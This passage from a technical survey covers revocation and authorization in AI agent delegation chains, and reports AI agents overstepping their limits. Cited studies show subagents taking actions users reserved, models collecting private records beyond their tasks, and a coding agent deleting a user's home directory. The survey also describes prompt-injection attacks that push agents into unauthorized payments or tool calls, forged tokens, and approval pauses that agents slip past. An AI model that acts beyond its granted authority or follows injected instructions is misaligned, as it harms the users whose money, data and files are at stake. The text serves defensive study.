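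Whether E's grant should survive may depend on why P revoked its own. Barbara Fox and Brian LaMacchia argued in 1998 that if an issuer revokes a certificate because someone has stolen the key, verifiers should stop accepting other certificates for that key too. Li and Feigenbaum disagree in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (2001). Under Fox and LaMacchia's rule, the payment service would have to check that neither P nor anyone else who had ever certified C had reported a theft before it could rely on E's grant to C, and any of them could block C by reporting one. Li and Feigenbaum want revocation to cancel only the certificate being revoked, which leaves P to warn E directly.

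Rivest's *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) suggested handling theft separately, through a bureau that would collect reports of stolen keys and issue "certificates of health" for keys not reported stolen. That would help if somebody copied C's key, but not if a prompt injection misled C, because C's key would still qualify for a certificate.

### VERA and agents with two sources of authority

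Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define revocation for AI agents on a graph in which each arrow, or edge, is a delegation. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose authority are:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a root, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that were reachable from a root only through e. The second column below shows its results if E's authority also comes from Alice. The third column shows a common shortcut, revoking the delegate and everything below it.

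| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that should lose authority | Agents the shortcut revokes |
|---|---|---|
| P to C | none | C |
| E to C | none | C |
| P to C and E to C | C | C |
| Alice to P | P, S, B, H | P, S, B, H, C |

The shortcut also stops C from handling Alice's expenses, which have nothing to do with the trip. A company that can revoke authority only within its own systems revokes too little, leaving H's authority in place.

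The table also shows why a program cannot work out the effect of each withdrawal from the original graph and then merge the results. If P and E both withdraw, the program gets "none" twice and leaves C with authority that nobody now grants. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and in about 21% of them the merged results missed at least one agent that should have lost authority. A program can avoid this error by removing all the withdrawn delegations before looking for paths, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

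Most of this restates the database result. If a graph has no cycles and times don't matter, VERA's formula and recursive revocation select the same agents. Liu and colleagues say they are not introducing a new algorithm, although they don't cite Griffiths and Wade. When times do matter, the results can differ. Suppose P authorizes C at 16:00, C starts an agent R at 16:05, and E authorizes C at 16:10. If P then withdraws, System R's rule removes R's authority, because C had only P's grant when it started R. Under VERA, R keeps its authority, because a path still runs from Alice through E and C to R. System R's result seems safer here, since C probably started R to do P's work.

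VERA adds evidence of which agents keep their authority after a revocation and which lose it. System R could check its own complete table of grants, but no single database holds every delegation between agents at different companies. In VERA, whoever announces a revocation supplies a signed path for each agent that keeps its authority, and a signed list of all the delegations that each revoked agent had accepted. A signed roster of agents prevents anyone from leaving an agent out. For 2,000 agents, computing the result took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds, mostly to verify signatures.

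Liu and colleagues also recorded runs of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals on them. VERA was right every time, but its own formula defined the right answer, so the other methods' results are more informative. Revoking everything below the delegate gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases, and revoking within one organisation in 49%. In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority from elsewhere, and revoking everything below the delegate cut it off every time. These percentages depend on the researchers' own workflows. In graphs they extracted from open-source LangGraph applications, the same method was wrong for 54.9% of delegations, which suggests that shared agents are common in real designs too.

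A payment service that checks certificate chains doesn't need VERA's list. If P withdraws its certificate for C, a chain through P fails and a chain through E still works, whichever agents are on the list. The list is useful to software that has to stop agents that are running or clear stored decisions.

### Why revocation doesn't fit the logic

PolicyMaker relies on monotonicity, which means that adding assertions never removes a conclusion. Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006) prove in *SecPAL* that their language has this property too. It is useful because the requester often chooses which credentials to send. B can't gain access by leaving one out, so the service can safely decide on incomplete evidence.

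B has an incentive to present statements that grant it authority, but also to withhold any statement that revokes it. A service that hasn't seen the revocation will approve B's request.

SecPAL deals with revocation before the logic starts. Each assertion has an identifier, and its issuer can revoke it or let someone else do so. If P's grant to B is number 4, P could write:

```
P says P revokes 4 if currentTime() > 16:30
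P says Alice can say0 P revokes 4
```

The second line lets Alice cancel the grant without waiting for P to act. The service first discards every revoked assertion, then evaluates the request using the rest, so the rules themselves stay monotonic. Nobody can revoke a revocation, because Becker and colleagues thought the rules for doing so would be too complicated for users. A revocation works only if the service has received it, which the logic cannot ensure.

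Li and Feigenbaum explain why this is hard. To conclude that nobody has revoked a certificate, the service needs complete and current information, and no distributed system can deliver news to everyone instantly. They suggest reading a certificate as a statement about the past. "At 16:00, P believed that B may spend $1,200 until 17:00" remains true even if P changes its mind at 16:30. A later confirmation from P gives the same belief a newer "fresh time". If the certificate is valid from t1 to t2, the service accepts it when:

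```
t1 <= now <= t2     and     fresh time >= now - d
```

The service chooses d, the maximum age of a confirmation it will accept. With d set to five minutes, a request at 16:40 needs a confirmation from 16:35 or later, which P would not give after Alice called off the trip. The service refuses the request if it has no such confirmation. Its information can still be out of date, but by no more than d.

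*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) applies a similar principle when an agent further up the chain is compromised. B's and H's credentials may remain valid after an attacker takes over P. The model does not revoke the credentials but reduces what B and H may currently do with them. By default, it also refuses a request if it lacks up-to-date information about the chain. If the alarm is false, reduced permissions are quicker to reverse than revocation. Li and Feigenbaum advised against temporarily suspending certificates, because an auditor then has to reconstruct every change of status to know whether a past request was valid.

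### Lists, confirmations and short-lived certificates

An issuer cannot revoke a certificate just by taking it off its website. As APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out, other computers keep copies. The traditional solution is a certificate revocation list, which the issuer signs and publishes.

Ellison and colleagues compare early revocation lists to the printed books of bad cheque accounts that supermarkets once kept at their tills. A clerk accepted any account that wasn't in the latest book to arrive. An attacker could defeat a digital version by blocking delivery of new lists, without breaking any cryptography. SPKI ruled out such lists and allowed these alternatives:

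- **Timed lists:** The certificate names the key that will sign the list, and every list has start and end times. Without a current list, the service must refuse the certificate.
- **Revalidations:** These work like timed lists but confirm that a certificate is still good.
- **One-time revalidations:** A request for confirmation contains a random number, which the signed reply repeats, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
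- **Short-lived certificates:** The issuer makes the certificate expire soon and issues a new one if it still agrees.

In SPKI, the validity periods of successive revocation lists must not overlap, so that two services can't reach different answers by holding different lists. This rule can delay a withdrawal. If the current list runs from 16:00 to 17:00, Alice's decision at 16:30 to withdraw B's authority cannot take effect until 17:00, when B's authority ends anyway. Ellison and colleagues advise issuers to choose the period by asking how long they would let others act on "a statement you know to be false". Short-lived certificates always require fewer signature checks than a certificate with a separate confirmation.

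Rivest objected to letting the issuer decide how recent the evidence must be. If someone uses an invalid badge to enter a sensitive room, whoever controls the door suffers the damage. That person may want evidence no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list cannot provide. Rivest therefore wanted the verifier to set the age limit and the requester to fetch whatever evidence it needed, usually a newly issued certificate. The verifier can refuse a request and state its limit, and it doesn't need to keep track of the requester while the requester gets newer evidence.

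Rivest also proposed certificates with two end dates. The issuer would guarantee the certificate until the first date and expect it to be good until the second. A verifier with little at stake could accept it between the two dates.

Li and Feigenbaum reply that the certificate can still go from valid to invalid between those dates, so the original problem returns. They also defend complete lists of revoked certificates because such a list confirms all the other certificates at once. This is efficient for a company server that handles many employees' requests, but not for a browser that checks only a few certificates. They agree with the main point, that the verifier usually bears the risk and should set the limit. If an insurer covers the verifier, then after a loss the insurer can demand proof that the verifier's evidence was recent enough.

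Either Alice or the payment service could bear the risk of an unauthorized payment. If the service has to refund such payments, it has good reason to demand fresh evidence. If Alice bears the loss, the service has little reason to make extra checks, so she has to protect herself as the issuer by giving P a credential that expires quickly. Ellison and colleagues acknowledged that both the issuer and the verifier might have a stake in the decision.

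### What ten minutes costs

Suppose five subagents each hold a credential that lasts ten minutes, and each acts once every two seconds. If Alice decides to stop them just after they renew their credentials, and the services rely on expiry alone, the subagents can still take

```
5 x (600 / 2) = 1,500 actions
```

Liu and colleagues give a general formula for this, v(TTL + δ), where v is the combined rate of action, TTL is the credential's lifetime and δ is the delay before news of the revocation takes effect. In this example, v is 2.5 actions per second and δ is zero. A 30-second delay would add 75 actions.

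| Credential lifetime | Actions possible after the decision |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1 minute | 150 |
| 10 seconds | 25 |

A shopper who buys something every ten minutes would make about one more purchase before a ten-minute credential expired. That lifetime is cautious for a person's credential but long for an agent's. A spending limit would still cap the money lost, but not the number of messages the subagents sent or files they deleted.

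Signing new credentials takes little computing. At the speed Prakash reported for AIP's simple tokens, renewing credentials for a thousand agents would take about 0.02 seconds of computing each minute. SPKI can need even less, because a chain expires as soon as any certificate in it does. Alice could renew only her own grant to P every minute and let the grants further down the chain last longer. If she stopped, every chain through P would fail within a minute, including H's, while C could still act for E. An expiry caveat on a macaroon has the same effect on every token derived from it.

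The main drawback is reliability. H would need a copy of Alice's latest grant every minute, and if her software went offline for a minute, all of P's agents would stop in the middle of their work.

### Work that is already under way

Suppose that at 16:20, before Alice called off the trip, H asked the payment service to reserve $650 and put a booking in the hotel's queue. At 16:30, Alice's software cancels P's task, the service revokes P's credential, and P's process ends. At 16:45, the hotel's computer reaches the booking in its queue and collects the money. The service checked H's authority when it reserved the money and might not check it again.

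*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar example to show that work can continue even after all three steps succeed. Cancelling a task changes only its status, ending a process stops only that program, and revoking a credential affects only services that check it. H might also have used its authority to obtain a separate credential from the hotel, and that credential would remain valid after P's was revoked.

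Zhu and Wang describe cancellation as cooperative in both MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents. In MCP, cancellation changes a task's state, but other parts of the system may take time to catch up. In A2A, the receiving agent attempts to cancel the task. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable, since a remote service may already have done something it cannot undo. A reply confirming the cancellation therefore doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

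### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Cancellation is unreliable even within one program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, so any failure came from the framework. Each program recorded when a tool's action, such as sending an email, took effect.

| Framework | Action took effect after cancellation? | Action took effect despite a timeout? |
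|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | no |
| CrewAI | yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | yes, and the caller had to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes |

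The same tool could stop properly or fail to, depending on how the framework ran it, and users would not normally see how it was run. OpenAI's framework avoids one failure by not allowing a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt.

Approval controls failed too. Suppose a model requests two actions in one step, paying a hotel, which needs Alice's approval, and emailing the hotel a confirmation. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email, so the hotel gets a confirmation even if Alice refuses the payment. All five frameworks that can request approval before an action behaved this way. CrewAI requests it only afterwards. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, the pause stopped none of the 577 actions in the same step as the approval request, but it held back all 331 actions in later steps that could have run in parallel.

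Models don't often produce such plans. On ten tasks written to invite them, GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models made changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. But whenever a live model produced such a plan in the tests, the action went ahead during the pause. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make a model produce such a plan.

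Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds actions while a decision is pending, drops rejected ones, ignores repeats, and blocks anything that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made. It cannot stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

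### Proving that a grant has no effects left

Zhu and Wang cite Khan's results and take up the case where the work has spread across several organisations. They define root-scoped quiescence, a state in which one particular grant from a root can no longer cause any new action at a set of listed services. If Alice's grant to P were that grant, the procedure would run like this:

1. A permanent record, or ledger, marks the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can use it to issue new authority.
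2. Each service sets up a fence, a check that rejects any later action resting on the retired grant. The service also lists the actions it accepted before the fence.
3. The software accounts for every remaining job, credential and reservation. Each must have ended, have gone through before the fence, or have moved to a separate grant.
4. Every message sent between services under the old grant must have a matching record that it was accepted, refused or expired.
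5. If nothing is missing, the software issues a signed certificate of quiescence.

Step 3 handles C more carefully than VERA does. VERA shows that C still has the authority E gave it, but C might use that authority to finish a payment that P requested. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, the job can continue only after a new decision that E's authority covers it, and the ledger records the change. If the job needed authority from both P and E, E's authority alone is not enough for it to continue.

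The procedure has three possible results. "Quiescent" means every check succeeded, "not quiescent" means the software found live work, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. A missing reply never counts as a success, no matter how long the wait.

Zhu and Wang prove that the certificate is never wrong if nine assumptions hold, and that the procedure eventually finishes if two more also hold. Some of the nine are ordinary, such as unforgeable signatures and records that survive a crash. Others require a lot from outside companies. The list must include every service and channel the work could reach, every service must have a working fence and truthfully report what it accepted, and every job must carry a complete record of where its authority came from.

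If H's company provides neither a full list of pending work nor a fence, the result stays indeterminate. Zhu and Wang show that no method can do better with the same evidence, because two remote systems can look identical from outside while only one still has a booking in its queue.

They tested a prototype on 17 cases. Seven of them had an action that was already scheduled when the attempt to stop it began:

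| What the test did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | accepted |
| Retired the grant, with no fence | 1 | accepted |
| Retired the grant and set up a fence | 2 | rejected |
| Did both, then restarted the ledger | 1 | rejected |
| Did both, then tried from a process that had opened the ledger earlier | 1 | rejected |

The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and work with a second source of authority. All 17 came out as expected, and a separately written checker produced the same results and rejected 44 falsified records. The comparison is good evidence that the fence is what stops late actions. But everything ran locally with dummy actions, and the names of outside services were only labels. The test does not show whether real companies could meet the assumptions, or would want to.

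Even a correct certificate doesn't undo actions already taken. If the hotel took the $650 before the fence, the booking remains in place. An agent also keeps whatever it has already read. Zhu and Wang treat reversing an action as a separate task that needs its own authority. Before revoking everything, Alice should therefore consider who will cancel the room, because B and H may be the only agents with permission to do it.

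## Why is a valid chain not proof that the user wanted the action?

Suppose Alice lets the trip go ahead. At 16:35, B pays $900 to a hotel miles from the station because it read a web page where an attacker had planted text to make agents book there. The credentials from Alice to P and from P to B are genuine and current, and they cover the amount, so KeyNote, SPKI and SecPAL would all approve a payment that Alice would not want.

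B is a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Both the problem and its best-known remedy are older than language models.

### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The compiler wrote these to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

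Tymshare kept its billing records in the SYSX directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write to SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy finds no fix inside the compiler. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. A special check for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the licence to write to SYSX.

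Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to use its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each file. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before it opened a file. An attempt to open the billing file with the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

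Switching hats resembles the compound principals "C for P" and "C for E" in the DEC calculus. Suppose P asks C to pay $2,000 for a room. P can authorize only $1,500, but C may spend $5,000 for E, Alice's expense workflow. If C requests the $2,000 without stating whom it is acting for, a payment service that accepts any valid chain will approve the payment using the chain through E. Software that is good at finding chains makes this mistake more likely, because it looks for any authority that justifies the request. If C has to state that it is acting for P, the request fails.

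Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. The compiler would no longer accept file names, so nobody could use one to trick it. Similarly, P could send C a credential with each payment request, and C would use only that credential.

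### An agent that chooses by reading

The capability solution relies on the compiler's code to choose the right capability for each output. The code writes statistics with one capability and debugging output with the other, and nothing in a customer's file can swap them. An AI agent receives names, data and instructions as a single stream of text and chooses how to use its authority based on that text. Even if B had a separate capability for every hotel, a web page could lead it to use the wrong one.

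Capabilities would still limit the damage. If B had capabilities only for hotels that P had approved, text containing an attacker's account number would achieve nothing. An ordinary tool call offers less protection because the model writes an account number as plain text and the host supplies the authority to pay it, as with the compiler's file name.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. If the page in effect speaks for B, the logic shows how much authority it borrows:

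```
page speaks for B                        in effect, with no credential
B speaks for P      regarding payments up to $1,200, before 17:00
P speaks for Alice  regarding payments up to $1,500, before 18:00

page speaks for Alice  regarding payments up to $1,200, before 17:00
```

The payment service has no evidence of the first line and would reject it if it did. But the conclusion correctly describes what the attacker can do. Attenuation still works, since no text on the page can make the service accept a $1,300 payment from B, but it doesn't ensure that Alice wanted the $900 payment.

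Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. An email inbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can put text in it. A credential chain is a path through the graph of authority. It leaves out the graph of content, which is needed to determine whether a piece of text was allowed to cause a payment.

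Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the same point with an instruction to delete a file. The deletion may be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on whose instruction led to it. They call an action secure only if four conditions hold:

- **Task alignment:** The agent is pursuing an objective the user authorized.
- **Action alignment:** This particular action serves that objective.
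- **Source authorization:** The instructions behind it came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** Information goes only where permissions allow.

To check source authorization, a monitor needs to identify which of the agent's inputs caused the action. B's signature doesn't supply this information. Siu and colleagues model it as the output of an oracle, a function whose answers they define without claiming that anyone can build a perfect version.

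### Missing checks and valid credentials

A more basic problem is that many agent systems don't check the request at all. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. ("Capability" here means a tool on the agent's menu, not a capability in Hardy's sense.) All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount or account, is allowed before running it.

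In a demonstration, a fixed model output proposed replacing the account that receives a simulated shop's money with an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that compares each call with the operator's list of tools, permitted values and spending limits, and refuses anything that doesn't fit. ScopeGate refused the call because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that had 40 tries and could read the reasons for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

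A companion test of 27 models measured how often injected text led a model to attempt an unauthorized call. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within each group, and one flagship model never attempted such a call. Wording also mattered. One model attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the text was a plain request, and in every trial when the text presented the action as part of the user's task. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, using one researcher's collection of attacks, not successful thefts.

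*Delegation Without Trust* studies delegation between agents, assuming that an attacker may completely control a model's output. It builds a typical system in which every subagent receives the same broad credential and the model decides what is permitted. Four kinds of attack all succeeded: misusing an agent's authority, reusing a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and acting through a compromised subagent. The paper also examines LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent, CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. The first three had no built-in limits on delegated authority. MCP had some, such as tying each token to one server, but nothing that narrows authority from one agent to the next.

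The paper then tests a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. It gives each subagent a short-lived token with narrower permissions, which only that subagent can use. The broker stopped all four attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the broad credential. The authors work for a company that sells a related product, and the tests did not use a live model.

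The paper lists the confused deputy among the attacks the broker stops, but the broker stops only misuse that falls outside the grant. It checks the tool and resource against the token and has no information about why the agent requested them. The remaining 1.5 actions make up the subagent's own task, and a hijacked agent could still carry them out for an attacker.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a chain of requests over the A2A protocol in a simulated health insurance claim. A client's request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its own messages, and a separate record carries the original authorization along the chain. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts and replayed requests.

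The attack that succeeded expanded the permissions the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent to include approving the claim. The check on the delegation path compared the agents' names with the expected sequence, but did not compare the permissions at each step. The test covered only that check, and in the full system an outsider without the right key could not have altered the record.

In a separate experiment, all the agents that create or check the authorization record shared one secret key, as the payment service and its customers would if they all knew a macaroon's root key. The attacker, the hospital's agent, used the key to change the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000 and produce a new code for the altered record. The insurer's agent accepted the record because every check succeeded. Donno and colleagues conclude that the code proves only that someone with the key wrote the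 record.

Most of these failures have remedies that predate AI agents:

| What went wrong | What the verifier saw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain changed the payout account | no check took place | conditions on each request, as in KeyNote |
| An attacker reused a stolen token | a genuine token | tie the token to its holder's key |
| The hospital's agent gained a permission | the right agents in the right order | compare permissions at each step, as in SPKI |
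| The hospital's agent raised €120 to €9,000 | a valid code from the shared key | have each delegator sign with its own key |
| B paid $900 to the wrong hotel | a valid chain and a permitted amount | none in the credentials |

The €9,000 claim passed every check, but it was still a credential failure. With SPKI certificates, the hospital's agent would have needed the private key of the patient's agent to change the limit. B's payment is different because no key, signature or limit is wrong. P could have prevented the payment by restricting B to certain hotels, but only if P had known in advance which hotels Alice would accept.

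### Signing the wrong requirement

If instructions can change between agents, one response is to sign them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 invented office tasks, such as setting up access for an employee. An orchestrator read the user's request and briefed two workers, and another agent merged their proposals into a decision. In the signed version, the orchestrator listed each requirement as an exact quotation from the request and added a condition that a program could test. Ordinary code discarded any quotation that wasn't in the request, signed the list, and later tested the final decision against it.

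With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attacks on the workflow led to decisions that broke a requirement in 69.4% of runs when the agents passed on a plain structured list, and in 9.0% when they passed on the signed list. When an attacker rewrote the list on its way between agents, the system acted on a forbidden decision in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list, because it checked the decision against the forged condition. With a signed list, it detected the change and refused to act, so it never acted on a forbidden decision but also completed no tasks.

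Errors made before signing were another matter. With no attacker at all, 14.6% of runs with the signed list still ended in a decision that broke a requirement. When Chen and colleagues replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, none did, so the errors came from how the model had read the request. They then added one hostile line to the text the orchestrator read:

| Model | Broke a requirement, no attack | Broke a requirement, hostile line added | Harmless requests refused by an extra check |
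|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came with a validly signed list that was already wrong when the orchestrator's software signed it. The extra check in the last column looks for missing requirements and suspicious wording before signing. It stopped all the injected decisions, but the researchers wrote its word lists from the same fixed templates used for the attacks, so it would probably do worse against new templates. It also refused many requests that contained no attack.

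These are small models, and stronger ones would probably extract requirements more accurately. But the weak point is in the same place whatever the model's size, because a signature protects a statement only from the moment of signing, and somebody has to turn Alice's wishes into a statement before that. Chen and colleagues point to the same problem in AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, where other researchers used product descriptions to steer agents into validly signed purchases the user had not intended.

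### Restrictions that fade between agents

An agent can also exceed what the user wanted without being attacked. For example, P may understand that Alice wants to approve the hotel before anyone pays, but tell B this in a way that makes her approval sound optional.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their simulated office tasks, a reviewing model correctly identified a step required before an action, such as a security review before sending a document outside the company. Another model wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action based on the note without seeing the full policy. One note described the missing approval as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The third model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

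The result depended on how the note treated the restriction:

| Handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |

When Sun and colleagues restored the full restriction to a set of damaged notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Adding a prompt to check authorization, without repairing the notes, reduced it to 1.6%. A correct final action is therefore poor evidence that the agents passed the instructions on properly, and the next agent to use the note might not have that prompt. The researchers chose handoffs likely to weaken a restriction and told the last model to treat the note as authoritative, so ordinary failure rates may be much lower.

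*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar loss in a 2026 experiment that involved no permissions. Three agents, working in sequence, turned a technical report into an advertisement. In all five groups of runs, the average drift in meaning was medium to high on a scale whose middle scores mean that important constraints were left out.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents affects such losses in *MasDrift*. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work but reserves other actions for approval. For example, the agents may prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. The agents had the tools to do both. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervisors divided up the work, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. The extra levels raised the share of tasks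 completed by only 4.6 percentage points. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% but completed fewer tasks. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the higher rate.

Testing each model separately would not have revealed the danger. A team with a strong lead model and weaker workers took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team using only the strong model.

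Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. One compares every proposed action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 points. The other uses attenuation, passing down the chain a policy that each step can only narrow. It blocked so much necessary work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. This is consistent with what attenuation promises, which is only that authority never grows. If one agent wrongly leaves out a permission, no agent below it can restore it, so a chain of careless delegators ends with too little authority to do the job.

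The experiment also shows where ordinary credentials would help. An agent that loses the words "don't issue the payments" still can't issue them if its credential doesn't allow it. Xu and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which someone asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorized. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI had warned two weeks earlier, in its safety report on the underlying model, that the model could go beyond what users intended and take destructive actions a task didn't call for. A credential limited to the project folder would have stopped the subagent from deleting anything outside it.

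Some limits are harder to put into a credential because they depend on what is appropriate. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has all the information it needs to draft a follow-up email, but also looks through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early. The models that overstepped least also completed fewer tasks. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable.

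Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use. They kept a task only if trial models overstepped in at least two of eight attempts, which makes high rates likely.

### Checking what the user meant

If neither the chain nor the instructions can be relied on to carry Alice's purpose, a system could try to check the purpose itself. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, attaches the user's original goal to every delegation, both as text and as an intent vector, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the text's meaning. Before an agent can delegate, a central service compares the proposed subtask with that goal in three steps:

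1. A filter rejects subtasks containing words associated with attacks.
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal.
3. If it finds a contradiction, but the subtask contains ordinary office words such as "verify" or "calculate" and none of the forbidden ones, the service allows it anyway.

Without extra training, the language model detected only 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples of government work, it detected 88.3%, but when used alone it also flagged 12.3% of harmless ones. The intent check caught 3 of the 23 subtasks (13%) that attackers had carefully reworded.

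The checker is itself a model and can make mistakes. Patil argues that no fixed procedure could do the job perfectly either, because the same words can describe a proper task or an abuse. "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" might mean a legitimate review or a search for excuses to refuse people. Patil gives eight such examples and draws an analogy to Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Patil doesn't claim to have proved that a perfect procedure is impossible.

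Patil also replies that stricter checks make up for the weakness, because SentinelAgent allows only listed operations and listed types of output. On Patil's own benchmark, the whole system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of 366 harmless requests. But the lists achieved this without the intent check, which only stopped some attacks earlier. B's $900 payment meets all three conditions under which Patil acknowledges an attack would succeed: it uses a permitted operation, produces a permitted type of output and sounds innocent.

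Other designs use meaning to choose which permissions to grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that selects a token's scopes by how well they match the meaning of the task, and CAPMAS does the same. Patil observes that one such design, ASTRA, matches tasks to scopes when it grants permission but doesn't check that later delegations keep to the same purpose. A good match also shows only that a permission is relevant to the task. The permission "pay for hotels" matches Alice's request, but it would still let B pay the wrong hotel.

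Mellafe Zuvic objects more strongly to letting a model set the limits on its own actions, since injected text that corrupts the action could corrupt the limits too. ScopeGate therefore takes its policy only from the operator. That works for a shop with one payout account, but Alice can't list acceptable hotels before anyone has searched for them. A model could draft the policy from her request alone, but Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's results suggest the draft would often be wrong. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends turning natural-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review, because instructions alone don't fully set limits.

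Where a program can test a requirement, it is a better choice than a language model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a program that tested decisions against the signed list caught 78.7% of those that broke a requirement. A language model given the same information caught 59.0% and raised many more false alarms. The program's misses came from faults in the list.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and proposes PAuth, in which the task is the authorization. A user who asks an agent to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase" authorizes exactly that transfer and nothing afterwards. No fixed permission could express this, because the amount depends on the balance at the time. The task has to be specific, such as "Pay $650 to this hotel for Friday night". "Find somewhere quiet near the station and don't overspend" would be too vague, so P would have to come back to Alice with a particular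 room before B could pay for it.

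## What does a key identify when the holder is an AI agent?

Suppose P finds a room for $650, Alice approves it, and B's host signs the payment with B's key. The signature shows the payment service that the request came from somebody who holds that key, but not whether B is still the agent P hired. B's operator may have copied the agent, restarted it from saved notes, moved it to a newer model or rewritten its instructions without changing the key.

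### One key, one holder

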